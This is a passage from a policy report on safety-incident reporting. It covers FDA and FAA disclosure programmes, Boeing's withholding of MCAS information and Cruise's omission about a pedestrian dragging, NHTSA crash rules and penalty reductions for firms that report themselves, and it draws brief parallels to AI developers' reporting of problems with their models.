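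The supervisor also needs some idea of what the test costs, or it may demand tests that cost more than they are worth. Polinsky and Shavell note that this is difficult when only the company knows the cost. The supervisor also has to check that the company ran the test properly and handed over the result. A company that must test but can choose the method may pick one that is unlikely to find anything.

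Drug approval meets these conditions fairly well. A company can't sell a new drug without evidence from trials, so it would lose the whole market by not running them. The FDA knows from long experience what those trials should measure. In 2005, it couldn't have specified exploratory genetic tests in the same way, because scientists didn't yet know which ones mattered. When a regulator can't yet say which tests matter, a promise like the FDA's may be more useful than a duty to test.

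After approval, the FDA depends more on what doctors and patients happen to tell the company. An editorial published with the *BMJ* study argued for active surveillance, in which a supervisor searches records from routine medical care for signs of harm. According to Shuren, the FDA had been developing such a system for devices since 2012. Active surveillance would let the agency notice a dangerous product even if the manufacturer reported late or never looked.

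### AI in drug applications

As with genetic tests, what a company should reveal to the FDA about its use of AI depends on how the company uses the results. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance on AI that produces information to support a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. According to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, the number of drug applications with AI components has risen significantly in recent years.

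The FDA's draft sets out seven steps for showing that a model is credible. According to Citeline's *US FDA Outlines 7 Steps To Establishing Model Credibility*, the company first defines the question it wants to answer and the model's role in answering it. It then assesses the risk, and makes and carries out a plan to show that the model can be trusted for that purpose. The law firm Sterne Kessler lists the problems the FDA had in mind, including biased data, opaque models and performance that drifts over time.

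Suppose a company uses AI to predict which patients in a trial are unlikely to suffer a dangerous side effect, and monitors those patients less closely. If the model is wrong, patients may be hurt and the trial may make the drug look safer than it is. The FDA would want to know what the model does, how much the company relies on it and how the company tested it. But if the company used AI only to choose which molecules to study, it generally would not need to explain the model, because the FDA judges the resulting drug on evidence about the drug itself. The draft therefore covers only part of a company's AI use.

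More guidance may follow. In January 2026 the FDA (2026) and its European counterpart released ten joint principles for AI in drug development, and RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that AI is among the topics of 85 guidance documents that the FDA's drug centre plans to issue. But turnover among the agency's leaders has made the pace of its AI plans uncertain, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*

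The boundary may be hardest to draw for AI that sorts reports of side effects. If a company's system labels a serious case as minor, the 15-day deadline no longer appears to apply, and the FDA may not hear of the case in time. The company may see the system as office software unrelated to decisions about the drug, and so never mention it. The FDA would then see fewer serious reports and, unaware of the system, might conclude that the drug had become safer.

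## Voluntary safety reporting in aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which supervises US airlines and pilots, goes further than the FDA did with genetic data by waiving penalties for people and companies that report their own violations. Anyone in aviation can report through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, employees of airlines and similar companies through the Aviation Safety Action Program, and the companies themselves through the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program.

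### Why pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, and everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

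The FAA wanted to collect such warnings, but pilots had little reason to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the agency recognised that its "regulatory and enforcement roles would discourage the aviation community from trusting" the programme. It therefore asked NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in April 1976.

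Each report form has a strip that identifies the reporter. NASA date-stamps the strip, returns it as a receipt and normally keeps no copy. It also removes identifying details from the report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that NASA has never breached this confidentiality.

The receipt is useful if the FAA learns of the violation in another way, such as from a controller. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if the pilot can prove they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found that the pilot committed another in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or events that show a lack of competence. If a report describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes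 it to the authorities with the reporter's name still attached.

Conduct that was not deliberate may still not count as "inadvertent". Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, an article from a law firm, describes a pilot who lost the waiver because a judge found the conduct neither deliberate nor inadvertent. The National Transportation Safety Board upheld the decision on appeal.

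For most honest mistakes, though, reporting protects the pilot and carries little risk. In the first section's inequality, C is close to zero because the FAA can't use the report against the pilot, while the expected penalty for staying silent is still p × F. A pilot is therefore better off reporting whenever there is a real chance that somebody else noticed the mistake.

### Reports from airline employees

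The FAA learns about hazards through NASA's system, but it can't use the system to have a particular pilot retrained, because nobody knows who the pilot is. The Aviation Safety Action Program, established in 1997, allows such retraining. An airline sets up a programme by agreement with the FAA and usually a union. By 2021, 262 operators had 767 of these programmes for pilots, mechanics, flight attendants and other groups, according to the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021).

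An employee sends a report to the airline's programme manager, who passes it to a committee with one member each from management, the union and the FAA. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) says the members must agree on whether to accept the report and what to do about it. If they can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept the report.

When the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee, and the airline can't use the report to discipline them. In return, the employee must complete any training or other corrective action the committee requires. The committee excludes reports of reckless or intentional violations. It also excludes reports that appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification, which the FAA can use in full as evidence. For other excluded reports, the FAA can use basic facts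 such as the flight number and the apparent violation, but must gather its own evidence.

Employees once had to report within 24 hours. Since 2020, the committee has been able to accept late reports if it thinks that is best for safety, and no deadline applies when the report is the only source of information about the event.

When one employee's report implicates a colleague who hasn't reported, the committee can invite the colleague to report too. If the colleague doesn't, the FAA may investigate. Two pilots who made a mistake together therefore each have a reason to report in case the other does. Similarly, some firms in Coglianese and colleagues' model disclose because they expect a rival to.

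### Disclosures by companies

The Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program covers violations by the airline itself, such as missed inspections. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's 2014 audit of the programme, *Further Actions Are Needed to Improve FAA's Oversight*, found that 98% of US airlines had taken part since 2008.

The airline must notify the FAA within 24 hours of detecting the violation, and generally before the agency learns of it by other means, so most accidents don't qualify. It must also stop the violation immediately, send a written report within 10 working days that describes a lasting fix, and later audit itself to check that the fix worked. The FAA then forgoes civil penalties, unless the violation was deliberate or raises doubts about whether the airline is qualified to operate.

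### Keeping reports from the public

A federal statute bars the FAA from disclosing certain safety information that people provide voluntarily. The agency implemented the statute through a rule known as Part 193. FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) explains that the rule is meant to encourage people to provide such information.

The FAA can protect a type of information only if it finds that the information is provided voluntarily, concerns safety or security, and helps the agency do its job. It must also find that disclosure would discourage people from providing more, and that secrecy is consistent with its safety duties. The FAA then refuses Freedom of Information Act requests for the information. It can share the information with other agencies that promise in writing to protect it, and a court can still order its release, according to the Code of Federal Regulations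 section *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected?*.

Part 193 covers information the FAA receives through a protected programme, but not the same facts if the agency gets them from another source. It also doesn't cover the copy in the airline's own files, so an injured passenger could still ask a court to make the airline hand it over. Banks have the same problem with internal memos that they show to examiners.

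### An altitude error

These reports often concern aircraft flying at the wrong altitude. Such cases made up 16% of the 1,072 reports that charter operators' employees filed through one group's programme in the first half of 2025, according to AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip, Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025).

Suppose a controller clears a flight to descend to 11,000 feet. The captain is busy with a checklist, and the first officer hears "10,000", repeats it to the controller and enters it into the autopilot. The controller misses the error. The aircraft is 600 feet too low before the controller notices and orders it to climb.

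That evening both pilots report the event to their airline's programme, and the airline sends copies to NASA. The committee judges the event an honest mistake, accepts the reports, and has the pilots take a short course on confirming clearances. The FAA closes the case without suspending either pilot. If the pilots had kept making the same mistake and the committee had excluded their reports for that reason, their NASA receipts could still have protected them from suspension.

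The FAA would have known about this event even without the pilots' reports, because the controller saw it. But radar shows only that the aircraft was too low. The reports add that the captain was running a checklist at the wrong moment and that the controller didn't notice the wrong reply. If several crews report the same confusion on the same route, NASA can issue an alert, and the FAA can change the procedure.

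If the controller hadn't noticed, the FAA would probably have learned of the event only from the pilots. Staying silent would then have carried no risk of a penalty, unless one pilot expected the other to report. A report is most useful to the supervisor in events like this, but the waiver gives pilots the least reason to file one, so the programmes also depend on pilots wanting to warn their colleagues.

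### What the reports have revealed

NASA has received more than 2.3 million voluntary safety reports since 1976. In February 2026 it received 8,846, of which 53% came from airline and air taxi pilots and only 3% from mechanics. It has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. In 2010, NASA told GAO that feedback indicated that corrective action had been taken on about 60% of its alerts. For example, reports from Minden-Tahoe airport in Nevada showed that aircraft might collide near a parachuting centre's drop zone, and the drop zone has since moved.

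According to InvestigateWest, a nonprofit newsroom, FAA officials told congressional investigators that without the reports they would not have known about 95% of the incidents in NASA's system and the airline employees' programme. This is the best available figure for the share of reports that are the supervisor's only source of information about an incident. It comes from the agency that sponsors the programmes, and outsiders would struggle to check it against radar records because the reports no longer contain identifying details.

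Some evidence also suggests that protection increases reporting. Air traffic controllers could always report to NASA, but the FAA employs most of them, so they had an extra reason not to report. After they got their own protected programme, their share of NASA's reports rose from about 1% to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Publicity for the new programme may explain part of the increase.

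Airlines that stayed out of the employee programme seem to have worried more about its cost than about leaks. FAA's *Voluntary Safety Programs* (2011) found that 62 of 94 airlines took part. Of the 44 reasons the others gave for not taking part, 13 were that the airline was too small or lacked resources, and only one concerned the protection of data. However, airlines that distrusted the FAA might not have told it so.

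The protections also limit what the supervisor can do with the reports. *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits* (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2009) describes an audit of the employee programme. The reports were on the airlines' computers, and confidentiality rules kept the auditors from analysing them. FAA headquarters received only quarterly summaries. One airline had 310 reports in a quarter, but its summary described three safety improvements and gave no information about the nature of the other reports. In 2010, GAO found that an FAA contractor could analyse reports from the programme, but usually without the date, flight number or airline, and only for three years. About 62% of the reports also reached NASA's public database.

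### Misuse as an amnesty

The 2009 audit began with the death of a mechanic in El Paso, Texas, in January 2006. He was looking for an oil leak in an engine while two pilots ran it at the gate. The pilots reported the accident to their airline's programme within 24 hours, and the programme's committee accepted the report. An FAA inspector who thought the pilots had intentionally disregarded safety complained to a confidential hotline. The FAA's member of the committee, who had once flown for the same airline, passed the complaint to the airline and the union. The pilots received warning letters.

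The inspector general argued that the programme should exclude accidents, since the government already investigates them. The FAA disagreed because it thought employees might be more candid with the committee than with investigators. The FAA's 2020 list of exclusions still doesn't mention accidents. According to the auditors' comparison, NASA's system has always been stricter about them.

In the FAA's surveys, 50% of respondents in 2005, 16% in 2006 and 25% in 2007 said that people saw the programme as an amnesty. The samples were small, with only 12 participants in 2006. Some committee members were reluctant even to recommend training when a report was the only evidence of a mistake, because they feared that recommending it would discourage others from reporting.

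Pilots, meanwhile, worried that the protection was too weak. Delta's pilots left the programme in December 2006, partly because the airline was giving extra flight tests to pilots who had reported mistakes. They stayed out for two years. Pilots at American Airlines, US Airways and Comair also left over disputes about corrective action. A remedy can therefore raise C enough to stop the reports, even if the supervisor sees it as training.

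### Protecting people and protecting firms

Pilots have little to gain from repeating a dangerous mistake, since they are on the aircraft, but an airline can save money by postponing an inspection or a repair. If it can keep disclosing the same violation without a penalty, disclosure may be cheaper than compliance. In 2008, the inspector general reported that the FAA had let Southwest Airlines repeatedly disclose violations of mandatory safety directives without making sure that the airline fixed the cause.

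The 2014 audit found that some of these weaknesses remained. Auditors reviewed 110 disclosures from 10 airlines, and 77 contained no details of an FAA follow-up inspection. Inspectors said they recorded inspections in other databases, but the auditors couldn't match those entries to particular disclosures. Three of the airlines had done none of the required self-audits.

One airline disclosed that it had missed mandatory battery inspections and promised to upgrade its maintenance software. It didn't complete the upgrade and missed another inspection. Even after the second disclosure, FAA inspectors didn't realise that the upgrade was incomplete. At another airline, a new inspector accepted three disclosures of flights with too few flight attendants before noticing that the FAA had already accepted nine similar ones.

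These cases show why a waiver for firms requires more checking than a waiver for individuals. The FAA has to know whether the firm corrected the cause, or it may be forgiving the same violation repeatedly. The cases don't show that the airlines were acting in bad faith, and the sample favoured airlines that disclosed often.

Protecting employees who report violations can also make it harder for their employer to conceal them. If a mechanic reports that managers skipped an inspection, the FAA's member of the committee will see the report. This gives the airline a strong reason to disclose its own violation, and the FAA can still accept the disclosure even though it already knows about the violation. In the inequality, protecting the mechanic lowers the mechanic's C and raises the airline's p. But the airline can withdraw from the employee programme at any time, so this works only while the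 airline values the programme enough to stay.

### Have the programmes prevented accidents?

Voluntary reporting programmes have probably reduced accidents, but there is no good evidence of a causal effect. The inspector general and GAO examined how the FAA ran the programmes and used the data, but did not assess whether they reduced accidents. NASA describes the number of accidents prevented as "unknowable".

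Fatal accidents are so rare that a small change in their number is weak evidence of a change in safety. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts 12 fatal airliner accidents in 2025 and 15 in 2024, a difference that could easily be chance. Aircraft, training and cockpit warning systems have also improved since 1976, which makes the effect of reporting hard to isolate.

The number of reports can't settle the question either. Charter operators' reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. Fewer things may have gone wrong, or employees may have grown tired of reporting. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the Air Charter Safety Foundation considers the year's decline encouraging but plans to watch for "Reporting Fatigue".

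A better study would use flight recorders, which capture altitude errors and unstable landings whether or not anyone reports them. Researchers could compare how often these events happened at each airline before and after it joined the employee programme. They would still have to account for any airlines that joined while improving safety in other ways.

### Compulsory reporting in Europe

The European Union requires much of the reporting that the United States leaves voluntary. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, gives pilots, controllers, mechanics and certain other staff 72 hours to report listed types of events, normally to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours to tell the national authority. The list includes accidental deviations of more than 300 feet from the intended altitude, so the pilots in the example would have had to report theirs. Staff can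 report other events voluntarily.

The regulation also protects the people it requires to report. Employers may not punish staff because of a report. Governments may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent violation that they know about only through reports, although national criminal law still applies. Staff lose these protections if they commit wilful misconduct or seriously disregard an obvious risk.

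Compulsory reporting adds a penalty for not reporting, which raises F, while the protection keeps C low. The combination should work best when somebody else is likely to notice the event. If nobody else saw it, the authority cannot tell that a report is missing, so a compulsory scheme depends on the reporter's trust as much as a voluntary programme does.

### Why reporting suits aviation

Two pilots and a controller usually observe an airline flight, and flight recorders and radar record it, so anyone who considers staying silent about an event has to expect that someone else will report it. In 2025, charter operators' employees filed 2,079 reports about 1,458 events, or about 1.4 per event.

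Near misses are frequent, and most harm nobody. An employee can report one without admitting to having hurt anyone, and the supervisor can find patterns without waiting for a crash. Airlines also share an interest in safety, because a crash at one can frighten passengers away from the others. An airline can warn its rivals about a confusing runway approach without revealing a commercial secret.

AI developers share some of these conditions. They have many near misses to learn from, and a serious accident at one company could bring stricter rules for all of them. But when a model misbehaves during internal use, a few engineers may be the only witnesses, and the company may hold the only record on its own servers. A candid report might also reveal what an unreleased model can do, which would be useful to competitors.

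Even in aviation, pilots and mechanics can report only what they notice. A pilot can report that an automated system behaved strangely, but not what a manufacturer such as Boeing already knew about the system's design.

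## Boeing and Cruise: automation problems withheld from regulators

Boeing expanded the operating range of new flight-control software on its 737 MAX without telling the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. In 2023 Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, briefed regulators about a crash without mentioning that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Internal messages from both companies show what employees knew and when, which is rare in cases of underreporting.

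### MCAS and pilot training

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and as a result its nose tended to rise in a steep, high-speed turn that airliners don't make in normal service. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down by adjusting the horizontal tail. At first MCAS could activate only in that turn, at about 60% to 80% of the speed of sound, according to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), in which Boeing accepted a statement of facts to settle a fraud charge.

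Boeing later extended MCAS's speed range down to about 20% of the speed of sound, so it could also activate around take-off and landing. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading made the software act as if the nose were too high, and it pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

Boeing disclosed MCAS's wider operating range to the FAA group that judged whether the aircraft met safety standards, but not to the Aircraft Evaluation Group. That group also needed to know, because it compared the MAX with the previous 737 and set the extra training for pilots. In 2015 Boeing had told it that MCAS worked only in the high-speed turn. Partly on that basis, in August 2016 the group provisionally chose "Level B" training, which a pilot could complete on a tablet in a few hours.

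That November, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX was flying a simulator when MCAS activated at low speed. He wrote to a colleague, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that nobody had told them about the change. Until then, the two pilots had made an honest mistake. But a week later the chief pilot asked the evaluation group to delete MCAS from its draft report, saying it operated outside normal flight, and he asked again in January. The group agreed. Its final report, in July 2017, required only Level B training and didn't mention MCAS, and neither did the manuals of US airlines.

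If the group had known, it might have required "Level D" training, which generally meant time in a full-flight simulator. Airlines would have had to pay for simulators and take pilots off revenue flights, which would have made the MAX less attractive to them. Boeing estimated the cost of simulator training at $243.6 million. The chief pilot also had a personal reason to protect Level B. In 2014 he wrote that if Boeing lost it, the blame would fall "squarely on my shoulders".

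The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the MAX suggests that others at Boeing shared the two pilots' motive. It describes 2013 minutes in which employees planned to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring more certification and training requirements. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training. Prosecutors, however, concluded that the fraud was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it.

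### The case against Boeing

In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.51 billion, made up of a $243.6 million criminal penalty, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. Prosecutors agreed to defer the charge for three years. Boeing admitted that, through the two pilots, it had "intentionally withheld and concealed" what they knew about MCAS.

Prosecutors charged only one individual, the former chief technical pilot, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. The jury had to decide whether he had defrauded the airlines that bought the aircraft, while Boeing had settled a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA group, so the verdict doesn't directly contradict Boeing's admission. But no court tested that admission at trial, and the company had commercial reasons to settle.

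In May 2024 the Department of Justice found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to build an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the deal. The two sides renegotiated for six months and dropped the plea, according to Fortune (2025). Under the new agreement, Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion and prosecutors would ask the court to dismiss the charge.

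The judge granted the dismissal in November 2025. He said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no authority to refuse the dismissal (Insurance Journal, 2026). An appeals court rejected the families' challenge on March 31, 2026. Two weeks later, the families asked the full court to review that decision (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*).

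Boeing's choice fits the reporting inequality well. Telling the evaluation group would have cost Boeing up to $243.6 million (C in the inequality). The 2021 criminal penalty was the same amount because the sentencing rules based the fine on what Boeing had saved. The rules allowed up to twice that amount, but prosecutors chose the minimum. A fine equal to the savings deters a firm only if the firm is certain to be caught.

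If F is instead the full $2.51 billion, silence is still profitable if the chance of detection is below about 10%. Boeing's employees may have thought the chance was much lower. Airline pilots were unlikely to report MCAS's wider operating range through their protected programmes because their manuals didn't mention MCAS. An employee who expected no crash would also have left most of the $2.51 billion out of the calculation, because it was compensation for the crashes and the grounding of the fleet.

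### What Cruise told regulators

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. But its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told regulators. According to the firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, an engineer posted in a channel with 77 employees at 3:45 on the morning after the accident that the taxi appeared to have moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees learned of the dragging before the day's main briefings.

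One of those briefings was for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The taxi's movement appears in notes from the preparatory meeting as the "biggest issue candidly" and something Cruise would "need to explain". The staff decided to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, and to discuss it if the regulators asked.

| Authority | What happened on October 3 | When it received or saw the full video |
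|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video cut out before the dragging, and Cruise didn't mention it | That afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Cruise didn't mention the dragging; the two sides dispute whether the full video played | October 13 at the latest |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Cruise didn't mention the dragging in a phone call; the two sides dispute whether it offered the video | October 19 |
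| San Francisco transport, police and fire officials | The video played properly, officials asked about the movement, and Cruise confirmed it | During the meeting |

Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with early news stories that wrongly blamed their taxi for the first collision. Well into the afternoon, the company was still telling reporters that the taxi had stopped immediately after hitting the woman.

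Cruise also sent NHTSA a written report that afternoon. The form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise left out the dragging. The paralegal who drafted the report said he hadn't known about it. Company policy required approval from the communications director and a deputy general counsel, who had attended the preparatory meeting. A week later, Cruise filed a second report saying it had no updates. It disclosed the dragging in its third report, on November 3, after General Motors pressed for a fuller account.

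### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It concluded that the evidence didn't establish that anyone at Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

The best evidence for this view is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours and showed it to city officials, who could easily have told the DMV. But some employees recalled a colleague at the DMV briefing being relieved that the regulators hadn't noticed the dragging. The law firm was working for Cruise and its owner, and it didn't interview the regulators.

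In November 2024, Cruise accepted a deferred prosecution agreement and admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to the Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The written report was concealment by Cruise's own admission, but the evidence about the briefings is more mixed. An admission in a settlement is weaker evidence than a conviction at trial, but it deserves more weight than the opinion of a law firm that Cruise and its owner had hired.

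### The fines and the lost business

Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million.

| Authority | Date | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspension of driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500, after Cruise had offered $75,000 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 |

NHTSA also required Cruise to produce a plan to improve its reporting and to attend quarterly meetings for at least two years, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. The criminal agreement ran for three years, according to Claims Journal (2024). Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* reports that prosecutors considered Cruise's prompt internal investigation and cooperation.

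The suspension hurt Cruise far more than the fines. The company paused driverless service in all its markets, recalled 950 driving systems and cut 24% of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it.

Only part of this loss was a penalty for withholding information. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit both for the taxi's behaviour and for the company's failure to disclose it, so Cruise might have been suspended even if it had been candid. General Motors said it was leaving the business because of growing competition and the cost of expanding.

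The inequality explains Cruise's behaviour less well than Boeing's. Cruise had something to lose by telling the DMV about the dragging, since the agency's director was due at Cruise's offices that morning to discuss expanding the San Francisco fleet. But the chance of detection was close to 100%, because other officials had seen the video or were about to receive it. Staying silent could delay discovery by only a few days, and it gave the DMV a second reason to suspend the permits. A firm that considered only money would have disclosed the dragging. Cruise's employees may have been as disorganised as the law firm concluded, or they may have thought only about getting through the next meeting.

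### The federal crash-reporting order

Cruise had to file its written reports under a Standing General Order that NHTSA issued in June 2021. Until then, according to Ballard Spahr (2023), NHTSA's sources of timely crash reports were limited and inconsistent between companies. The order applies to named manufacturers and operators. It covers automated driving systems, which can do all of the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which can steer and control speed at the same time while a human supervises.

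The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), requires a company to report a crash on a public road if the system was in use during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The crash must also have involved a death, a hospital visit for treatment, an airbag deployment, or an impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, a crash also counts if a vehicle has to be towed away.

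The company has five calendar days to report such a crash, whereas Cruise had to file its first report within a day and an update within ten. Less serious crashes involving automated driving systems, including those likely to cause more than $1,000 in property damage, have a monthly deadline. For example, if a driverless taxi knocks over a cyclist, its operator has five days to report the crash even if the cyclist is unhurt. If the taxi only dents a parked car, causing $1,500 in damage, the operator can wait until the 15th of the following month.

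The five-day deadline was part of the 2025 amendment, which took effect that June. NHTSA's chief counsel said the changes would let companies "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). Some people had expected NHTSA to repeal the order, but Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the agency kept the order's basic structure. In 2026, NHTSA sought approval to collect the reports for another three years.

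Most of what companies report to NHTSA becomes public. They can ask the agency to keep only three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. Cruise should have described the dragging in the narrative. Publishing narratives makes omissions more likely to be detected, because a victim or witness can spot them. It also gives companies a reason to write less, since plaintiffs and reporters will read the same text. Cruise's policy was to have its communications director approve these reports, which suggests that the company had the public in mind.

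A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. At the full rate, a report filed 30 days late could cost about $836,000.

The reporting deadline starts to run when the company has notice of a crash. News stories and unverified claims count as notice, so a company can't wait until it has confirmed the facts. But if only the car's own data reveal the crash, a company that retrieves the data slowly gets more time to report. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla after finding that the company had reported numerous crashes several months late. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection and said it had fixed it. The explanation may well be true, but the order gives companies little incentive to look for such problems.

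The order also covers only crashes. If a company discovers in a simulation that its taxis can't detect a person trapped underneath, it doesn't have to file a crash report. It may have to recall the taxis under a separate law on safety defects, but first somebody has to decide that the finding is a defect.

### How the facts came out

The FAA's evaluation group learned about MCAS's wider operating range only after the first crash, almost two years after Boeing's pilots had discovered it. Even then, one of those pilots told the group that he hadn't known about it earlier. Investigators needed the pilots' chat messages to show that they had known before the crash.

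Cruise's omission lasted days rather than years because several authorities were involved. Forbes reported the dragging on October 6 after a San Francisco politician told the magazine about it, and the DMV learned of it from another government agency. Inside the FAA, the group that knew about MCAS's wider range didn't tell the group that set pilot training. The two groups had separate staff and reporting lines, so Boeing could tell the FAA about the change and still keep it from the training group.

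Both cases became public because the software was involved in serious harm. If another manufacturer withheld a similar change and its aircraft never crashed, the supervisor would probably never find out. The known cases therefore can't show how common such omissions are, and they make withholding information look more expensive than it usually is. Suppose 50 manufacturers each save $240 million by withholding a change, and one of them has a crash and pays $2.5 billion. The average loss is $50 million per firm, much less than the $240 million each saved, but the public hears only about the firm that crashed.

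The known cases probably also have better written evidence than most, because prosecutors can more easily charge a company whose employees recorded what they knew.

Cruise's settlement with NHTSA revealed some omissions that might otherwise have stayed hidden. The company reviewed all its past reports under the Standing General Order and amended four of them to add necessary details about what its driving system had done. NHTSA could look for similar omissions by other companies by comparing a random sample of their reports with their vehicles' recordings. The FAA could also check, at little cost, whether each design change that a manufacturer reports to its airworthiness staff has reached the group that sets pilot training.

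## Penalty reductions for firms that report themselves

Cruise corrected four old crash reports only after a settlement with its regulator required it to review them. Many authorities offer lower penalties, known as self-reporting credit, to get firms to come forward sooner. The reduction must be large enough to persuade firms to report, but small enough that the remaining penalty still deters violations.

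### How large the reduction should be

Kaplow and Shavell showed that a reduced penalty can lead firms to report themselves without weakening deterrence. In the first section's example, a violator that stayed silent had a 10% chance of paying a $20 million penalty, an average cost of $2 million. If firms that report pay $1.99 million, a violator does slightly better by reporting. A firm deciding whether to break the rule still expects a violation to cost about $2 million, whether or not it would report, so it has about as much reason to obey as before.

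The supervisor saves money because it does not have to look for the firms that report. For example, it might oversee 1,000 firms, of which 300 have broken the rule. Without a reduction, it inspects 100 firms at random, catches about 30 violators and collects $600 million. With the reduction, all 300 violators report and pay a total of $597 million. The supervisor then needs only 70 inspections to keep the chance of inspection at 10% for the remaining 700 firms. Kaplow and Shavell also count it as a benefit that violators pay a known sum instead of risking a much larger one.

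A larger reduction would weaken the rule without producing more reports. If firms that reported themselves paid only $500,000, a firm could gain $1 million by breaking the rule, report itself and keep half the money.

The right reduction therefore depends on the chance of detection. A firm that considers only the penalty will report when the share it would still have to pay is smaller than its chance of being caught. For a $20 million penalty:

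| Reduction | A reporter pays | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of detection is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10 million | 50% |
| 75% | $5 million | 25% |
| 90% | $2 million | 10% |
| 100% | Nothing | 0% |

By 2000, 21 US states had passed laws that gave firms some legal privilege for their environmental audits, and some also offered immunity for violations that firms found and corrected (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000, *Environmental Self-Auditing*). Guerrero and Innes compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003 and found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution and government enforcement activity. Sweeping immunity increased pollution and inspections, which Guerrero and Innes attribute to firms having less reason to prevent pollution. States that chose sweeping immunity may also have differed in other ways, but the result matches the theory.

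### Early repair

Reports are more valuable when the harm is still going on. Innes (1999) pointed out in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* that silent firms clean up only when an authority catches them. If storage tanks are leaking and the chance of detection is 10%, nine out of ten silent firms will leave theirs leaking, while firms that report can start repairs at once.

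But a duty to repair also makes reporting more expensive. Suppose the repair costs $1 million. Staying silent then costs the firm 10% of $21 million, or $2.1 million on average, so it will report only if the penalty for reporters is below $1.1 million. If the repair costs $3 million, staying silent costs $2.3 million on average, and the firm won't report even if the supervisor waives the whole penalty.

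Problems with AI could easily fall into the second group. A bank that admits its lending model is faulty may have to rebuild the model, recheck thousands of old decisions and compensate the applicants it wrongly rejected. That could cost more than the bank expects to lose by keeping quiet, in which case even waiving the entire fine would not persuade it to report.

### Violations a firm has to look for

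Kaplow and Shavell assume that violators know what they have done, but large firms often don't know about their own violations. Occidental Petroleum, for example, estimated that it had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at just four facilities in Texas.

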